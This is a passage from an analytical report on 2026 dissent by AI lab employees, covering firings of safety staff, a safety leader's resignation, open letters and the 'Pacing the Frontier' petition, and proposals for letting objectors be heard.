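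They ask OpenAI to do three things: keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, stop developing models that are harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and they feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to back out. OpenAI let in teams from Apollo and Transluce in November, which is good evidence against that fear but doesn't show that its own researchers now feel safe talking to those teams.

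### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the news of the firings, David Robinson criticised OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI sprinted from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, and wanted labs to work as rigorously as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

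Robinson may have left OpenAI before anyone was fired. Sina's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said on 3 October that he had left the previous week. The dates therefore don't strongly support a link between his resignation and the firings, though many people will make one.

His criticism has more weight than most because he was responsible for telling the public how safe each model was. In that job, he could describe the risks in the report on a launch, but he apparently didn't have enough power to slow the launches down.

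### Public dissent that labs put up with

Labs often tolerate staff who criticise them in public, as Anthropic did when two of its safety leaders agreed with much of Jacob Coxon's warning. In February 2026, staff at rivals Google and OpenAI jointly published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter had more than 450 signatures when Engadget reported on it, almost 400 of them from Google staff.

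About half of the signatories gave their names, which suggests that many didn't expect to lose their jobs. Newspapers covered the letter, so the executives it addressed almost certainly knew about it. Google still signed its classified deal with the Pentagon two months later.

### The July 2026 petition

The largest collective effort so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that employees of several frontier labs published on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI development deliberately.

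The employees who signed the open letter asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction is a large part of why so many people signed. People could support the request even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and they did not have to agree on how bad the risks were.

The number of signatures grew quickly, so published figures differ. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The highest exact figure is the 1,324 that the programmer Simon Willison gave on 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes a count by lab from the first evening:

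| Company | Signatories, 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn gives only rough staff counts, and OpenAI's total later rose to 394, but the great majority of staff at all three companies didn't sign. The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei and Pachocki, as well as OpenAI's chief research officer and Meta's chief AI scientist, so this was hardly a revolt against management.

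Some of the comments were much stronger than the petition. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. People at frontier labs rarely express doubts about capabilities research this directly, and Penington could do so under his own name.

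Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition was too soft. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He particularly disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which implies that AI is a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz agreed in part but thought the vagueness was worth accepting to get the signatures.

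Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI also responded favourably, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and offering to help the government develop the tools. Altman also said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each does better individually by refusing to.

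It is harder to name anything a lab did because of the petition. OpenAI had partly paused its training that summer, but this followed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's 14-day wait came four months later, after Amodei had given other reasons for changing his mind. The labs agreed in September to work with outside evaluators, which is useful but doesn't control the pace of development. The petition probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, but the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

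### Whether an objector can be heard without leaving

None of these cases involves a lab firing somebody just for saying that it should do less capabilities research. The experience of an employee who says so still depends heavily on how managers respond:

| Managers' response | Example | Could an objector be heard from inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict speech | OpenAI's exit contracts | Yes, but without hearing much from people who had left |
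| Close the team | AGI readiness | Yes, but nobody had the job of objecting |
| Dismiss staff | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | No, and their colleagues may now hesitate |
| Tolerate dissent | The letter on military AI | Yes, but Google signed its deal anyway |
| Endorse the request | The July petition | Yes, on a request that applied to every lab |

Labs have listened most readily when doing so required little sacrifice. The petition's signers asked for government action that would also have applied to rivals, so a lab could endorse it without changing its own plans. Dropping the non-disparagement terms also gave up little once the public knew about them. Balesni wanted companies to give up designs that might work better, a much larger sacrifice, though his request may have had nothing to do with his dismissal.

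The 2026 petition suggests that speaking up has become safer, but it doesn't establish that researchers can safely criticise their employers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter criticising the companies and asking them for "a right to warn" without retaliation. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. Two years later, hundreds of their colleagues signed a warning about AI, many of them by name, but their own chief executives or chief scientists had signed it too.

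Anonymous channels could help, and Anthropic has had one since at least 2024 for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is of little use for objections to capabilities research, because most of that research breaks no policy. An engineer who thought the lab was wrong to train a model on the detector group's tool would have no breach to report. Neither would anyone who disagreed with Anthropic's decision to remove its commitment to pause, since that decision changed the policy.

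In 2018, Paul Christiano suggested that companies mark certain public statements as ones employees could anonymously contradict, and display the employees' caveats beside them. If OpenAI had marked its promise of computing power to Leike's team, a member could have added that the chips weren't arriving, months before Leike resigned. The scheme would work poorly for secrets that only five people know, because managers could guess who wrote the caveat. A company could also decline to mark its most doubtful statements. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI committee that received the researchers' letter, so he is well placed to propose the scheme again.

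Outside organisations have some bargaining power here too. Before signing with a lab, the detector group could ask for written permission for named employees to discuss how the lab uses its tool, including their objections. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he would have been much safer with a written list of what he could tell them.
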